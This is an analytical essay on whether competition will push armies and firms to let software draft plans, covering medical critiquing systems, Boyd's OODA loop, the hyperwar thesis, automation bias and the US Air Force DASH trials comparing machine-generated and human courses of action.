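# Competitive pressure to drop human-drafted plans in military and commercial settings

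## Who drafts a plan and how competition could change that

Armies, airlines, shops and hospitals all depend on plans, and until recently people drafted nearly all of them. A staff officer writes a scheme for an attack, a buyer writes a purchase order, and a pricing analyst draws up next month's fares. Software can now produce many such drafts in seconds, and sometimes the drafts are better. One could argue from this that organisations that keep human drafters will lose to rivals that do not. This argument applies only to drafting, and people may still approve plans or carry them out after software has taken over writing them.

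The weekly order at a small grocery involves three separate roles: proposer, reviewer and executor. The manager is the proposer, who originates the plan. On Monday the manager looks along the shelves, remembers that the school fair is on Saturday, and writes a list with extra soft drinks and ice. The owner is the reviewer, who judges the plan, and halves the ice before signing. The wholesaler who delivers the goods and the assistant who shelves them are executors.

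In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) drew a similar line, splitting a decision into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation and monitoring. They observed that organisations typically give initiation and implementation to the same people, and that large companies keep ratification and monitoring in other hands so that nobody has exclusive control of a decision made with other people's money. People far down the hierarchy can initiate decisions because much of the relevant knowledge is hard to pass on, which makes it easier to let whoever has it make the proposal. That reason is weaker when the knowledge is sales data that software already holds, but it still applies to the school fair if only the manager has heard about it.

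### Three arrangements

People and software can share the work on a plan in several ways, and three of them matter most here.

In one arrangement, a person drafts the plan and a machine critic, which is software that looks for faults, reviews it. For example, a grocery manager writes the stock list for a fair, and a program flags that bread sold out by noon at last year's fair.

In another, a person supplies the concept and software fills in the detail. The manager types that the shop should stock up for the fair, put drinks first and be sure not to run out of bread, and the program turns this into quantities for four hundred products. The result still counts as a human-drafted plan, because its main idea and choices come from a person. If the manager had typed only "order for next week", and the program had found the fair in a local calendar and built the order around it, the plan would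 count as machine-drafted, even though a person typed first. Some plans will fall on the borderline between these two cases.

In the last arrangement, software drafts and a person reviews. The program sends the manager a finished order every Monday, and the manager either accepts it or changes it (an override). The person's contribution depends on how well they review, and there are reasons to doubt they will review well. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which concerns language models in military decisions, describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions and disregard evidence against them. Heavy workload, high stakes and lack of time all make it worse, and all three are common in military headquarters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends bringing AI into command and control but warns that the human role could shrink to a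 reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept".

A person who drafts a plan and has a machine critique it can also be careless, accepting or ignoring all of the machine's comments. But that person has still thought about the plan, whereas nobody has if a machine drafts it and a careless reviewer approves it.

### A machine critic in the operating theatre

Programs that critique human plans predate the present wave of AI. Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist, built one called ATTENDING in the early 1980s. Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care*, describe how it worked. The physician entered details of the patient and the operation, then a complete plan: which drugs to give beforehand, how to put the patient to sleep, how to place the breathing tube, and which drugs to use to maintain anaesthesia. The program stored the possible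 choices as a network in which each path was a complete plan and each step had a list of risks for particular kinds of patient. It traced the physician's path, looked for nearby paths with fewer risks, and produced a critique in a few paragraphs of English.

In one example, a physician proposed using thiopental to anesthetize a man who had severe asthma and might also have lost blood volume. The program's critique listed two risks, airway spasm and a fall in blood pressure. It offered ketamine as an alternative because ketamine supports blood pressure and opens the airways, and the physician then chose which drug to use.

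The program left the proposal to the physician, although it contained enough knowledge to suggest a plan of its own. A system by Harrison and Johnson, by contrast, used about a thousand rules to turn a patient's details straight into recommendations. Rennels and Miller argued for leaving the proposal to the physician because anaesthetists legitimately differ in how they practise, and much of the choice is subjective. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, also claimed social, medical and medicolegal advantages over systems that in effect told physicians how to practise. None of these reasons depends on the physician's draft being better than the program's.

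*Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994) recounts that the developers of ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment, first had it issue recommendations, and found that doctors resented having to justify themselves each time they overrode one. So the developers turned it into a critic. The program was as capable as before and still worked out its own treatment plan, but it held that plan back, asked the doctor for one first, and discussed the differences.

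Gertner's own work shows what might be lost through such deference. TraumAID, a University of Pennsylvania program for treating chest and abdominal wounds, drafted plans for 97 real cases, and expert judges compared them with the care the patients had actually received. The judges rated the actual care unacceptable in 14 cases and the program's plans in 4. Gertner still proposed using TraumAID as a critic that would comment only when the physician's plan had a significant fault, arguing that surgeons would not, and should not, give up their own reasoning to follow a computer. The study doesn't settle whether that was wise, because it compared plans that nobody had to carry out with treatment as it really happened. It also didn't compare the program alone with a surgeon using it as a critic, which is the comparison that matters for deciding whether humans should keep drafting plans. Having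 the surgeon plan first would sacrifice little if the critic prevented most of the ten additional unacceptable cases.

Critics vary in how much they catch. Hypercritic, a program that Gertner also reviews, analyzed the records of patients with high blood pressure. It missed several sorts of fault that a panel of eight physicians had raised, though the comments it did make agreed well with theirs. More recent critics do better. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* describes DiscovErr, which checks the treatment of type 2 diabetes against clinical guidelines. Two diabetes experts both judged 89% of its comments important, and its comments were more complete than the medical experts' own. This is an easy case for a critic because guidelines exist. A battle or a price war has none, so a critic may need a full rival plan before it can make useful comments.

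### How a military staff drafts a plan

Armies formally divide planning between commanders and their staffs. In the US Army's military decision-making process, the staff starts work when an order arrives from the headquarters above. The staff analyses the mission, and the commander decides what the unit must achieve and gives guidance on how to do it. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a chart of the Marines' similar procedure, lists the products of this first step as an approved mission statement, the commander's intent and guidance for later steps. Staff officers for intelligence, operations, supply and other areas then develop several courses of action, each a candidate plan for the whole operation. They play each one through against the enemy's likely responses and compare the results. The commander picks one, and the staff writes it up as an operation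 plan or order, which Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* lists as the end product in its summary of Army doctrine. Subordinate units receive the order and start the same process themselves. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that mistakes made early in the process become increasingly troublesome as planning goes on.

The staff mostly proposes the plan, the commander reviews it and partly shapes it through guidance, and the units below carry it out. Software can fit into this process in three ways. It can play the enemy against a course of action that officers have written, work out the timings and fuel for a concept the commander has sketched, or generate the courses of action itself. Products that do the last of these are already on sale. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military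 AI Risks* that defence contractors have built command applications that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it.

### The links of the competitive argument

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares companies that do not adopt AI to a clothing company that still uses manual looms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those willing to cede substantial control to AI, and may be unable to compete at all.

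Both statements cover more than drafting. The power loom took over the weaver's work of execution, but somebody still had to choose the pattern, and "oversight" means review. A firm could drop its human drafters and keep strict oversight, or keep its drafters and automate every later step. The claim that competition removes human drafters in particular therefore needs a separate argument, which has several steps, any of which may fail.

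It starts from the claim that machine drafting gives an advantage after the organisation has paid for checking. Let V be what a plan is worth once someone has carried it out, D the cost of drafting it and R the cost of reviewing it, with m for the machine's plan and h for the person's. Machine drafting is ahead when

V<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>m</sub> − R<sub>m</sub> > V<sub>h</sub> − D<sub>h</sub> − R<sub>h</sub>

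Time counts on both sides, since hours cost money and many plans lose value when delayed. The right-hand side should describe the best human arrangement available, usually a person with a machine critic.

Some invented figures for the grocery show how much depends on R. Suppose the manager spends three hours a week on the order at £20 an hour, or £60, while a program costs £10 a week. If the manager skims the program's order in half an hour, the total is £20 and the shop saves £40. If the manager checks all four hundred lines properly, which takes two and a half hours, the total is £60 and the shop saves nothing. But if skimming misses two errors a year at £1,000 each, that costs about £38 a week, nearly all of the £40. The program could still be worth using if it ordered better, for instance by wasting less fresh food, but then the case for it depends on V, which somebody has to measure.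 *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon which finds that effective human oversight gets harder as AI improves, so better software may not reduce the cost of checking.

The next step in the argument is that the advantage changes results against rivals. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that a firm's success depends on its position relative to its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. In a shop with weekly sales of £30,000, a saving of £40 a week is about an eighth of one per cent of sales, too little to attract customers through lower prices. If the shop's profit is 2% of sales, however, the same £40 is about 7% of profit, and a chain that saves it in every branch can open more branches. In war, a better or faster plan improves the result of a battle or campaign only if planning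 was what held the force back, rather than fuel, ammunition or the state of the roads. The idea of hyperwar, in which human decisions all but vanish from the fighting, rests on the assumption that decision speed matters most. Trials that compare machine plans with human ones, such as the US Air Force's, give evidence mainly about the quality and speed of the draft, and much less about who would have won.

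The last step in the argument is that hold-outs, the firms or forces that keep human proposers after a rival has automated drafting, then lose. Economists disagree about how large a disadvantage a firm can survive. Fama and Jensen held that the surviving form of organisation is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. By that standard, any lasting disadvantage is fatal. Alchian's standard was weaker, since he held that loss-making firms disappear and firms that make any profit at all survive. He granted that the two standards are equivalent under perfect competition, but thought perfect competition a very implausible assumption. The difference matters for hold-outs because one with a good location, loyal customers or a patent can keep using a costlier way of planning for years, while one in a market with thin margins and identical goods probably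 cannot.

### Three ways to lose

A firm that keeps human-drafted plans can go bankrupt, and an army that does so can be defeated, which ends that way of planning along with the organization. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical model of firms that employ people and AI, suggests that this could happen abruptly. Improving AI can gradually lower the human share in firms that mix the two, but if the industry has already split into machine-only and human-only firms, a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the human-only firms at once. If that is right, the fact that human-only firms are doing well today is weak evidence that they will survive the next year.

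More often, the hold-out probably copies its rival and adopts machine drafting. Alchian expected people who cannot tell which action is best to adopt what successful firms have in common, which also spares them a decision that would be hard to excuse if it went wrong. But they may copy something that did not cause the success. A supermarket chain with automated ordering, for example, may be thriving because of its store locations. Widespread adoption is therefore weak evidence that machine drafting confers an advantage, even though it still displaces human drafters. Copying may also be hard to undo. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the skill, so a company that later wants its planners back may find that nobody has trained any. Armies have a further reason to copy, since they seldom fight major wars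 and must judge their rivals' methods largely from exercises and reports.

Someone higher up can also order the change. In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations grow alike through coercion and professional norms as well as imitation, and that the main force behind this had passed from the market to the state and the professions. A ministry can tell a headquarters to use a planning tool, and a head office can take the Monday list away from every store manager by memo, whether or not a rival shop has automated anything. The managers then lose their role as proposers even if the company was under no threat. Authority can also protect human drafting, as when a law or treaty reserves it for people. Such a rule is a form of the fiat that Fama and Jensen excluded when they opened their article with the condition "absent fiat".

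## The argument from speed, from the OODA loop to hyperwar

The usual military argument for letting software draft plans is that the side that decides faster wins. This argument goes back to John Boyd, a fighter pilot who retired from the US Air Force as a colonel in 1975 and spent much of the next two decades giving briefings on why some forces beat others. Boyd wrote very little, so his theory survives mostly as slides. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018) is an edition of 327 of them, as they stood in August 1987.

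### Boyd's loop

Boyd started from dogfights. A pilot whose fighter can gain and lose energy faster and turn more tightly than the opponent's can choose when to fight and can make an attacker overshoot. Boyd extended this idea to conflict in general. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by making sense of it, decides, and acts, which gives both sides something new to observe. Boyd advised operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's cycle, so that the adversary keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

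Boyd treated speed as one way to make the enemy's picture of the battle inaccurate, so that the enemy would over-react to some things and under-react to others. His slides also recommend distorting what the enemy observes. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, adds that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down.

In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026), a new edition of one of his briefings, Boyd called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Orientation consists of the impressions of the world that people form from heritage, tradition, experience and unfolding events. Two staffs could therefore read the same radar picture differently. One that has fought this enemy before might recognise a feint, while the other mistakes it for the main attack. If the second staff drafts its plan faster, it will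 send its reserve to the wrong place sooner.

Boyd opened that briefing by criticizing the response to a run of American command failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and the failed attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980. The military had added more sensors, computers and displays, and Boyd thought this mistook hardware for the solution. He wanted leaders and subordinates to share so much experience that they understood each other without long orders. This would save time by reducing how much planning had to pass up and down the hierarchy. He cited the brief directives of the Prussian general Moltke as a historical example, and the Battle of the Somme as a contrasting case of rigid control from the top. He also warned that rapidity and variety without harmony and initiative end in chaos.

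The armed forces took up the theory in stages. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces its influence through the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* of 1989 to the network-centric warfare of the mid-1990s, which aimed to speed up decisions by linking sensors, commanders and precision weapons. Over this period, the loop largely became a slogan about completing the cycle faster. One likely reason is that militaries can easily measure hours and buy faster computers, but they cannot buy shared experience. By 2022 the Department of Defense was proposing AI for its command systems to make its decision cycle faster than an adversary's, and speed is again a theme of the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum on AI.

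### The hyperwar thesis

In July 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. As quoted in the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, they defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the OODA loop, making each cycle nearly instantaneous. Both men had a commercial interest in the subject, since Allen was on SparkCognition's board by 2018 and the company's press published their later book.

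They developed the argument over several years and never set it out as a proof, but it comes to roughly this:

1. People decide slowly, get tired, and can attend to only a few things at once.
2. Software doesn't have these limits and is cheap to copy, so a force that relies on it has an almost unlimited supply of decisions at every level.
3. Such a force can coordinate many weapons at the same moment and concentrate them where the enemy has no time to reinforce.
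4. An enemy with a much slower loop cannot respond in time, and loses even if its army is larger.
5. So each side has to hand most decisions to machines or accept defeat.

The first three steps come from an extract from the book, by Husain and Allen. The fourth comes from Husain's *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (2021). For the last step, the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, also by Allen and Husain, argues that the benefits of a tighter loop are too large to ignore.

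Much of this concerns aiming, flying and shooting, but some of it concerns planning. Husain and Allen expect people to provide broad inputs while machines plan, execute and adapt. Their example is choosing where to strike, which requires working out many "branches and sequels" (alternative versions of a plan and the operations that follow it). Planners already estimate the outcome of a fight by comparing the strength of the two sides. Husain describes software that could divide the battlefield into cells of space and time, make that comparison in every cell, and search for the plan that inflicts the most damage with the least movement and loss. It could improve by playing against itself millions of times. Husain argues that no human commander could follow thousands of these comparisons as they change.

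In a 2017 C4ISRNET interview, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict*, Husain left people to decide whether to start a war and to supply the commander's intent. A human-drafted plan requires more of them. Intent gives the purpose of an operation, such as stopping the enemy from reaching the port, and the machine would supply the main idea of how to do it. A commander who adds "hold them in the north and cross the river in the south" is still the proposer, even if software then works through all of Husain's cells. Adding that instruction takes very little time, and nothing in the five steps rules it out.

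### What drafting time is worth

The argument that a slower loop leads to defeat depends on how much slower the loop is, and therefore on what else the cycle contains. Suppose a brigade learns that the enemy has shifted position. Its staff takes 2 hours to draft a plan, the commander takes 1 hour to approve it, and the units take 9 hours to move, for a total of 12 hours. If software drafts the plan instantly, the cycle still takes 10 hours.

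More generally, if D is the drafting time, A the approval time and M the time needed to carry out the plan, instant drafting speeds up the cycle by a factor of

(D + A + M) / (A + M)

For the brigade, this ratio is 12/10, or 1.2. In 60 hours, the automated side completes six cycles and the hold-out completes five. That advantage might decide a close battle, but a 10-hour cycle is far from the near-instant cycle of hyperwar. Engineers would gain the same advantage by building a better bridge that cut movement time from 9 hours to 7.

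The factor is much larger where thinking takes up most of the cycle. All the figures below are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Task | Drafting | Approval | Action | Cycle | Cycle with instant drafting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a brigade | 2 h | 1 h | 9 h | 12 h | 10 h | 1.2 times |
| Stopping a missile | 25 s | 5 s | 10 s | 40 s | 15 s | 2.7 times |
| Repairing a software flaw | 10 h | 1 h | 1 h | 12 h | 2 h | 6 times |

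Missile defence also has a hard deadline. If the missile arrives after 30 seconds, a crew with a 40-second cycle cannot fire in time, while a crew with a 15-second cycle has time for two attempts. A brigade that arrives two hours late usually finds a worse situation, but it can still join the battle.

Two things could strengthen the case for automating the brigade's planning. Planning repeats down the hierarchy, so if a division, a brigade and a battalion each spend 2 hours drafting and 1 hour approving before the same 9-hour move, the cycle is 18 hours and instant drafting cuts it to 12. The saving is smaller if the lower staffs start work before the higher ones finish, and Boyd's short directives are meant to save the same hours without software. Forces may also come to move faster. If the brigade's weapons are drones that can reach the target in an hour, the cycle is 4 hours and instant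 drafting halves it. Husain envisions many such forces, so the move may not always take 9 hours.

The time needed to check a machine's plan could weaken the argument from speed. A commander who has followed the staff's work for two hours can approve the result quickly. If the same commander needs three hours to check a machine's plan, the cycle is back to 12 hours.

### The person at the decision step

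A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person makes the decision, the loop cannot run faster than that person. According to the article, an adversary who removes the person can complete the loop orders of magnitude faster.

The article's main evidence comes from cyber defence. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell to one year around 2021 and one month in 2025, then fell below one week and one day in 2026. The tracker projected one hour for later in 2026 and one minute by 2028. AI tools can now find a flaw and write the repair, which then waits for a person to review it. A one-day review, which was harmless when attackers needed a month, is too late when they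 need an hour.

In this example software already writes the plan, and the human reviewer causes the delay. The article also states that it makes no general case for autonomy, and it lists planning among the areas where human judgment adds real value. Even a writer who takes the ceiling seriously therefore offers little support for using it as an argument to remove human drafters from a headquarters. The brigade's timing also gives that argument little support. A person who needs an hour does impose a one-hour minimum, but the brigade already needs at least nine hours to move.

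Pressure for speed can also undermine human review without formally removing it. The article cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to generate lists of targets in Gaza. Operators were under such pressure to strike quickly that they approved targets they could not properly check. The article calls this the worst of both options, since the reviewer adds delay and very little safety. If a force automates drafting to move faster and relies on human approval to catch the errors, the same pressure for speed may make that approval ineffective.

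A person can stay in charge of the main choices despite the ceiling by making them earlier. White (2026), of the US Army War College, describes the Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome air-defence systems as predicting where a threat will be and firing automatically, under conditions that people have set beforehand. For example, an officer might write in the afternoon that the ship should engage anything fast and inbound, take the nearest threat first and hold four interceptors back. At night, the software applies the officer's instructions in seconds. The ceiling limits only the choices that a person has to make after the information arrives, though a plan written in advance can't cover what its author didn't foresee.

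### Can automation feed itself?

*Strategic Discontinuity in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2025) describes a self-accelerating process in which war at human speed becomes harder to sustain, so armed forces adopt autonomy out of necessity. When one side automates, it moves faster. The other side's planners then have less time before their information goes out of date, so they automate too, which shortens the time available to any human planners the first side still has.

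How far this goes depends on what else limits the pace. Suppose the enemy changes the situation every 12 hours, and a staff spends 3 hours, a quarter of that time, drafting and approving its response. If the enemy then automates its own drafting and approval and moves every 9 hours, the staff uses up a third of the time available. The staff is worse off, but the pressure stops growing there, because the enemy's pace now depends on how fast its vehicles can drive, which further automation of planning won't change. Vehicle speed doesn't limit the pace in network defence, and the Zero Day Clock's figures look much more like a self-reinforcing process.

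Quantity could have a similar effect. A staff that can direct twenty aircraft by hand may be unable to direct two thousand drones, however much time it has, and each side has a reason to build more drones if the other does. But the staff would be struggling with details, such as where each drone goes and when it recharges, and software can handle those while a person still chooses the main idea of the plan.

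White accepts that urgency and necessity are driving the change but warns about where it leads. White's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which wiped out roughly a trillion dollars of market value in minutes. White blames it on competing trading algorithms. In the military version White imagines, a faulty sensor reading triggers one country's automated response, which triggers the other's, and a nuclear crisis begins before any leader knows about it. If that is a real possibility, both sides would be better off slowing down, even if each is right that it cannot do so alone.

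Adapting quickly between battles may matter more than running faster decision cycles within them. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Clark, Patt and Crone attribute Ukraine's success against Russia's Black Sea Fleet to adaptation between engagements. Ukrainian forces changed their software, equipment and tactics faster than the Russians could respond, and kept a larger fleet out of open water. A brilliant decision in one fight helps the unit that made it, but an enemy countermeasure can then cancel the advantage. Machine drafting might also speed up this slower cycle, but only if the bottleneck is planning rather than factories, testing or training.

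### Orientation and judgment

Critics of speed mostly start from the part of Boyd's theory that the slogan left out. Raska agrees that AI promises large advantages, but notes that Boyd saw the real advantage in disrupting the adversary's orientation. Software trained on past data might produce a picture of the battle sooner but make it less reliable, because several AI systems of uneven quality have each reinterpreted the same event. Raska's history gives some support to the view that skill can matter more than equipment. American aircraft over Vietnam carried advanced missiles, but one type succeeded less than 12% of the time. The US Navy's results improved dramatically after it began the Top Gun programme of realistic combat training in 1969. However, this evidence is about pilots and applies only indirectly to military staffs.

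Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, goes further, arguing that AI cannot reliably replace, or even complement, people in making sense of a strategic situation. War is full of deception and surprise, the enemy tries to change the rules, and for some cases, such as nuclear war, there is almost no data to learn from. Johnson draws on the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who separate prediction from judgment. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as where the enemy's reserves probably are, while judgment means deciding what matters, such as how many casualties a bridge is worth. As machines make prediction easier, human judgment becomes more important, because there are more predictions to act on and people still have to decide what to use them for.

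Husain, who supports automation, complains that sceptics assume nobody will ever build an AI that can fight autonomously for long periods because none exists yet. He cites a simulated dogfight contest in 2020 in which AI beat a human F-16 pilot, and says that in his experience "AI eventually wins". A dogfight lasts minutes and has a clear winner, so this is weak evidence about planning a campaign. But his broader argument has become stronger since 2022, because Johnson was describing systems that did well at games and other narrow tasks, and that description fits today's general-purpose models much less well. The objection that there is too little data has held up better, though human officers have the same problem, since few of them have fought a major war.

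Husain also concedes part of the critics' case. In the interview with C4ISRNET, he said that reducing human control too much, too soon, puts transparency and safety at risk, while keeping too much of it leaves a force vulnerable to enemies with faster decision loops. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how much human control to keep.

It is less clear that any of this protects human drafting in particular. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing among courses of action that a machine has written, and Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction seems compatible with that. The best argument for keeping people as proposers is that a reviewer sees only what the proposer offers. Johnson cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's point that software has power over people when it selects what they see without disclosing what it left out. If a program presents three ways of crossing a river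 and has discarded the option of waiting a week, even a commander with excellent judgment may never think of waiting. Having a person draft the plan and a machine then criticize it reduces that risk. In the brigade example, this would take at most 2 of the 12 hours, plus the time the criticism takes.

White's objection concerns what happens when nobody pauses. In a loop, people see the results of an action and correct their view. In White's "predict-act" system, software forecasts the enemy's move and acts as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold, though it may have no account of why the enemy would make that move. An enemy who learns what triggers the system can feed it false signals. White recommends high thresholds in an ambiguous crisis and lower ones in fast defensive fighting, where delay can get people killed. White also recommends random audits in which staffs reconstruct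 by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. The audits would take up some of the time automation had saved, but they would keep people in practice.

### Which plans have to be fast

Speed is a strong reason to drop human drafters when drafting takes up most of the cycle and nobody could have done it beforehand. Repairing newly discovered software flaws meets both conditions, and assigning drones to moving targets probably does too. Missile defence is a mixed case because officers can write the priorities in advance, but software has to match interceptors to a particular salvo within seconds.

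For the movement of a brigade, full machine drafting should be compared with the best human arrangement. If the commander or a staff officer takes 20 minutes to settle the main idea, and software then fills in routes, timings and fuel almost at once, the cycle takes 10 hours and 20 minutes, against 10 hours for a fully machine-drafted plan. A difference of about 3% is unlikely to decide many battles. Speed is therefore a good reason here to stop drafting whole plans by hand, but hardly a reason to stop staffs from drafting the concept themselves. The 20 minutes would matter more against drones that arrive in an hour, since the cycle would then take 2 hours and 20 minutes instead of 2 hours.

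The American Security Project expects tactical decisions to go to machines and strategic ones to stay with people. That fits Boyd's observation, quoted by Johnson, that in large organisations cycle time rises with the level of command, and the faster rhythm of small units has to work within the slower rhythm of the whole. Many of the questions that Johnson most wants to keep for people, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives or when to seek peace, also come up so rarely that spending an hour on them would do little harm. But the length of the cycle matters more than the seniority of the person deciding, and rank is only a rough guide to it. An ambush by a single platoon can take days to prepare, while a head of government who receives a warning of nuclear attack may have minutes to respond.

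Speed matters least for the plans that staffs write in peacetime, such as those for defending a border or building up supplies before a campaign. Finishing such a plan in an afternoon instead of six months does not get troops to the border any sooner. It does save labour, and it lets the staff redo the plan whenever the intelligence changes, which may be valuable if war comes with little warning. Beyond those benefits, the case for using software would depend on it drafting better plans than the staff does.

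## The US Air Force trials of machine plans against human plans

A series of US Air Force trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) provides some of the most direct public evidence on whether software drafts better plans than people. In each trial, programmers spend about two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. The Air Force holds the trials at an unclassified site in Las Vegas so that companies and allied forces can join easily.

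In a forerunner to the later trials, held in September 2024, eight companies and a military team spent three days refining software that generated courses of action, and battle managers then examined it for two days. Henley, in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*, an official Air Force account, reported that people still developed courses of action almost entirely themselves, using software that only displayed information. The organisers considered each tool's speed, correctness, completeness and ease of use. Completeness meant taking account of every available aircraft and weapon, so that the person choosing would not miss a good option. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team, said the early results exceeded human ability but that the data did not yet support a final judgment.

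### DASH-1

DASH-1 took place in April 2025, with four companies, a military coding team, and battle managers from the United States and Canada. The software was given something on the battlefield, such as a ship, and had to work out which actions towards it, from attacking it to resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. This was a narrower task than drafting a plan.

The battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through similar scenarios with the new software. According to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), people using the software took about a seventh as long to decide. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate. Because the run without the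 software came first, practice may explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of the sevenfold gain in speed.

### Two accounts of DASH-2

During DASH-2 in the summer of 2025, six companies and a military team built software tools to choose the best available weapon for destroying a target. The developers watched crews work without help before building the tools, then compared crews working alone with crews using them.

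The official results appeared in September. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software answered in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people alone, and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and the organisers estimated that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

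Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the trials, gave reporters a more cautious account that month. People had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the difference in speed at 400-fold. But some of the software's plans were not viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in enough checks, and expected later versions to do better.

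The two accounts agree on speed, since eight seconds is under ten. They can also both be right about quality, because software can be as accurate as people and still produce bad plans if people do too. Claude gave no error rate for the software or the people, so nobody can confirm this from the published figures.

The numbers of options are harder to reconcile. Three plans in 16 minutes is about 11 an hour, and the official figure of 30 times as many would make that about 340. Ten plans every eight seconds would be 4,500 an hour, much closer to the two companies' 6,000. The official figure might be an average across all the teams, or it might count only the options that crews put forward with the software's help.

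At equal accuracy, generating more solutions also means generating more faulty ones. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 faulty ones. A reviewer wouldn't need to read them all but would need a way to find a good one, and Claude's example suggests that the faults can be easy to miss.

### DASH-3

DASH-3, which was under way in September 2025, comes closest of the three trials to testing drafting. Six companies and a military team built tools to generate whole courses of action, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft after damage to their home base. Others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

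Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gave the official results. The software produced courses of action in under one minute, and 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning made-up or irrelevant outputs. Henley also quoted an official who said the software was "up to 90% faster", although going from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95%. The small difference suggests that the two figures come from different measurements.

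Henley did not report who the evaluators were, how many plans they judged, or what made a plan viable. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave operators a starting point, so a plan judged viable may still have needed work.

### How much of the gap is real

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind DASH-3, listed many of the trial's limits in an interview for the Breaking Defense article *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Several probably lowered the human score. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave them one hour, and put them under stress. Most of the operators had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One operator was an enlisted airman with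 two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators normally work with classified networks and real performance data, but in the trial they had unclassified stand-ins.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The operators often forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. Software can provide this advantage without drafting the plan. For example, a machine critic with the same spreadsheets could flag that an operator had chosen a missile with too short a range. DASH-3 compared software with unaided people, so the 48% score doesn't measure how well people could plan with such help.

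Other conditions favoured the machine. The company behind the 97% score had put all the briefing data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The figure of under one minute excludes this work, although it is part of drafting a plan. A force could prepare its missile tables once and reuse them, but the commander's guidance changes with each operation. Preparation will probably take less work as software gets better at reading untidy documents.

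The 97% is also the score of only the best of several tools. The top score in a trial tends to overstate how well that tool would do next time, and the other tools' scores would show how much depends on choosing the right supplier. But a force buying software would also pick the best tool, and luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 48% and 97%.

Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, errors were independent, and no later step caught them, only about 67% of plans would be free of errors. People make mistakes at each step too, but an officer who has followed a plan from the start may notice when a later step contradicts an earlier one. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

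The use of unfamiliar problems weakens the trial less than it seems to, because wars also present staffs with situations nobody has trained for, and software that can handle them is valuable. The trial gives fairly good evidence that software can beat unaided people working in a hurry on unfamiliar problems, but much less evidence about an experienced staff doing its usual job.

### Checking as the bottleneck

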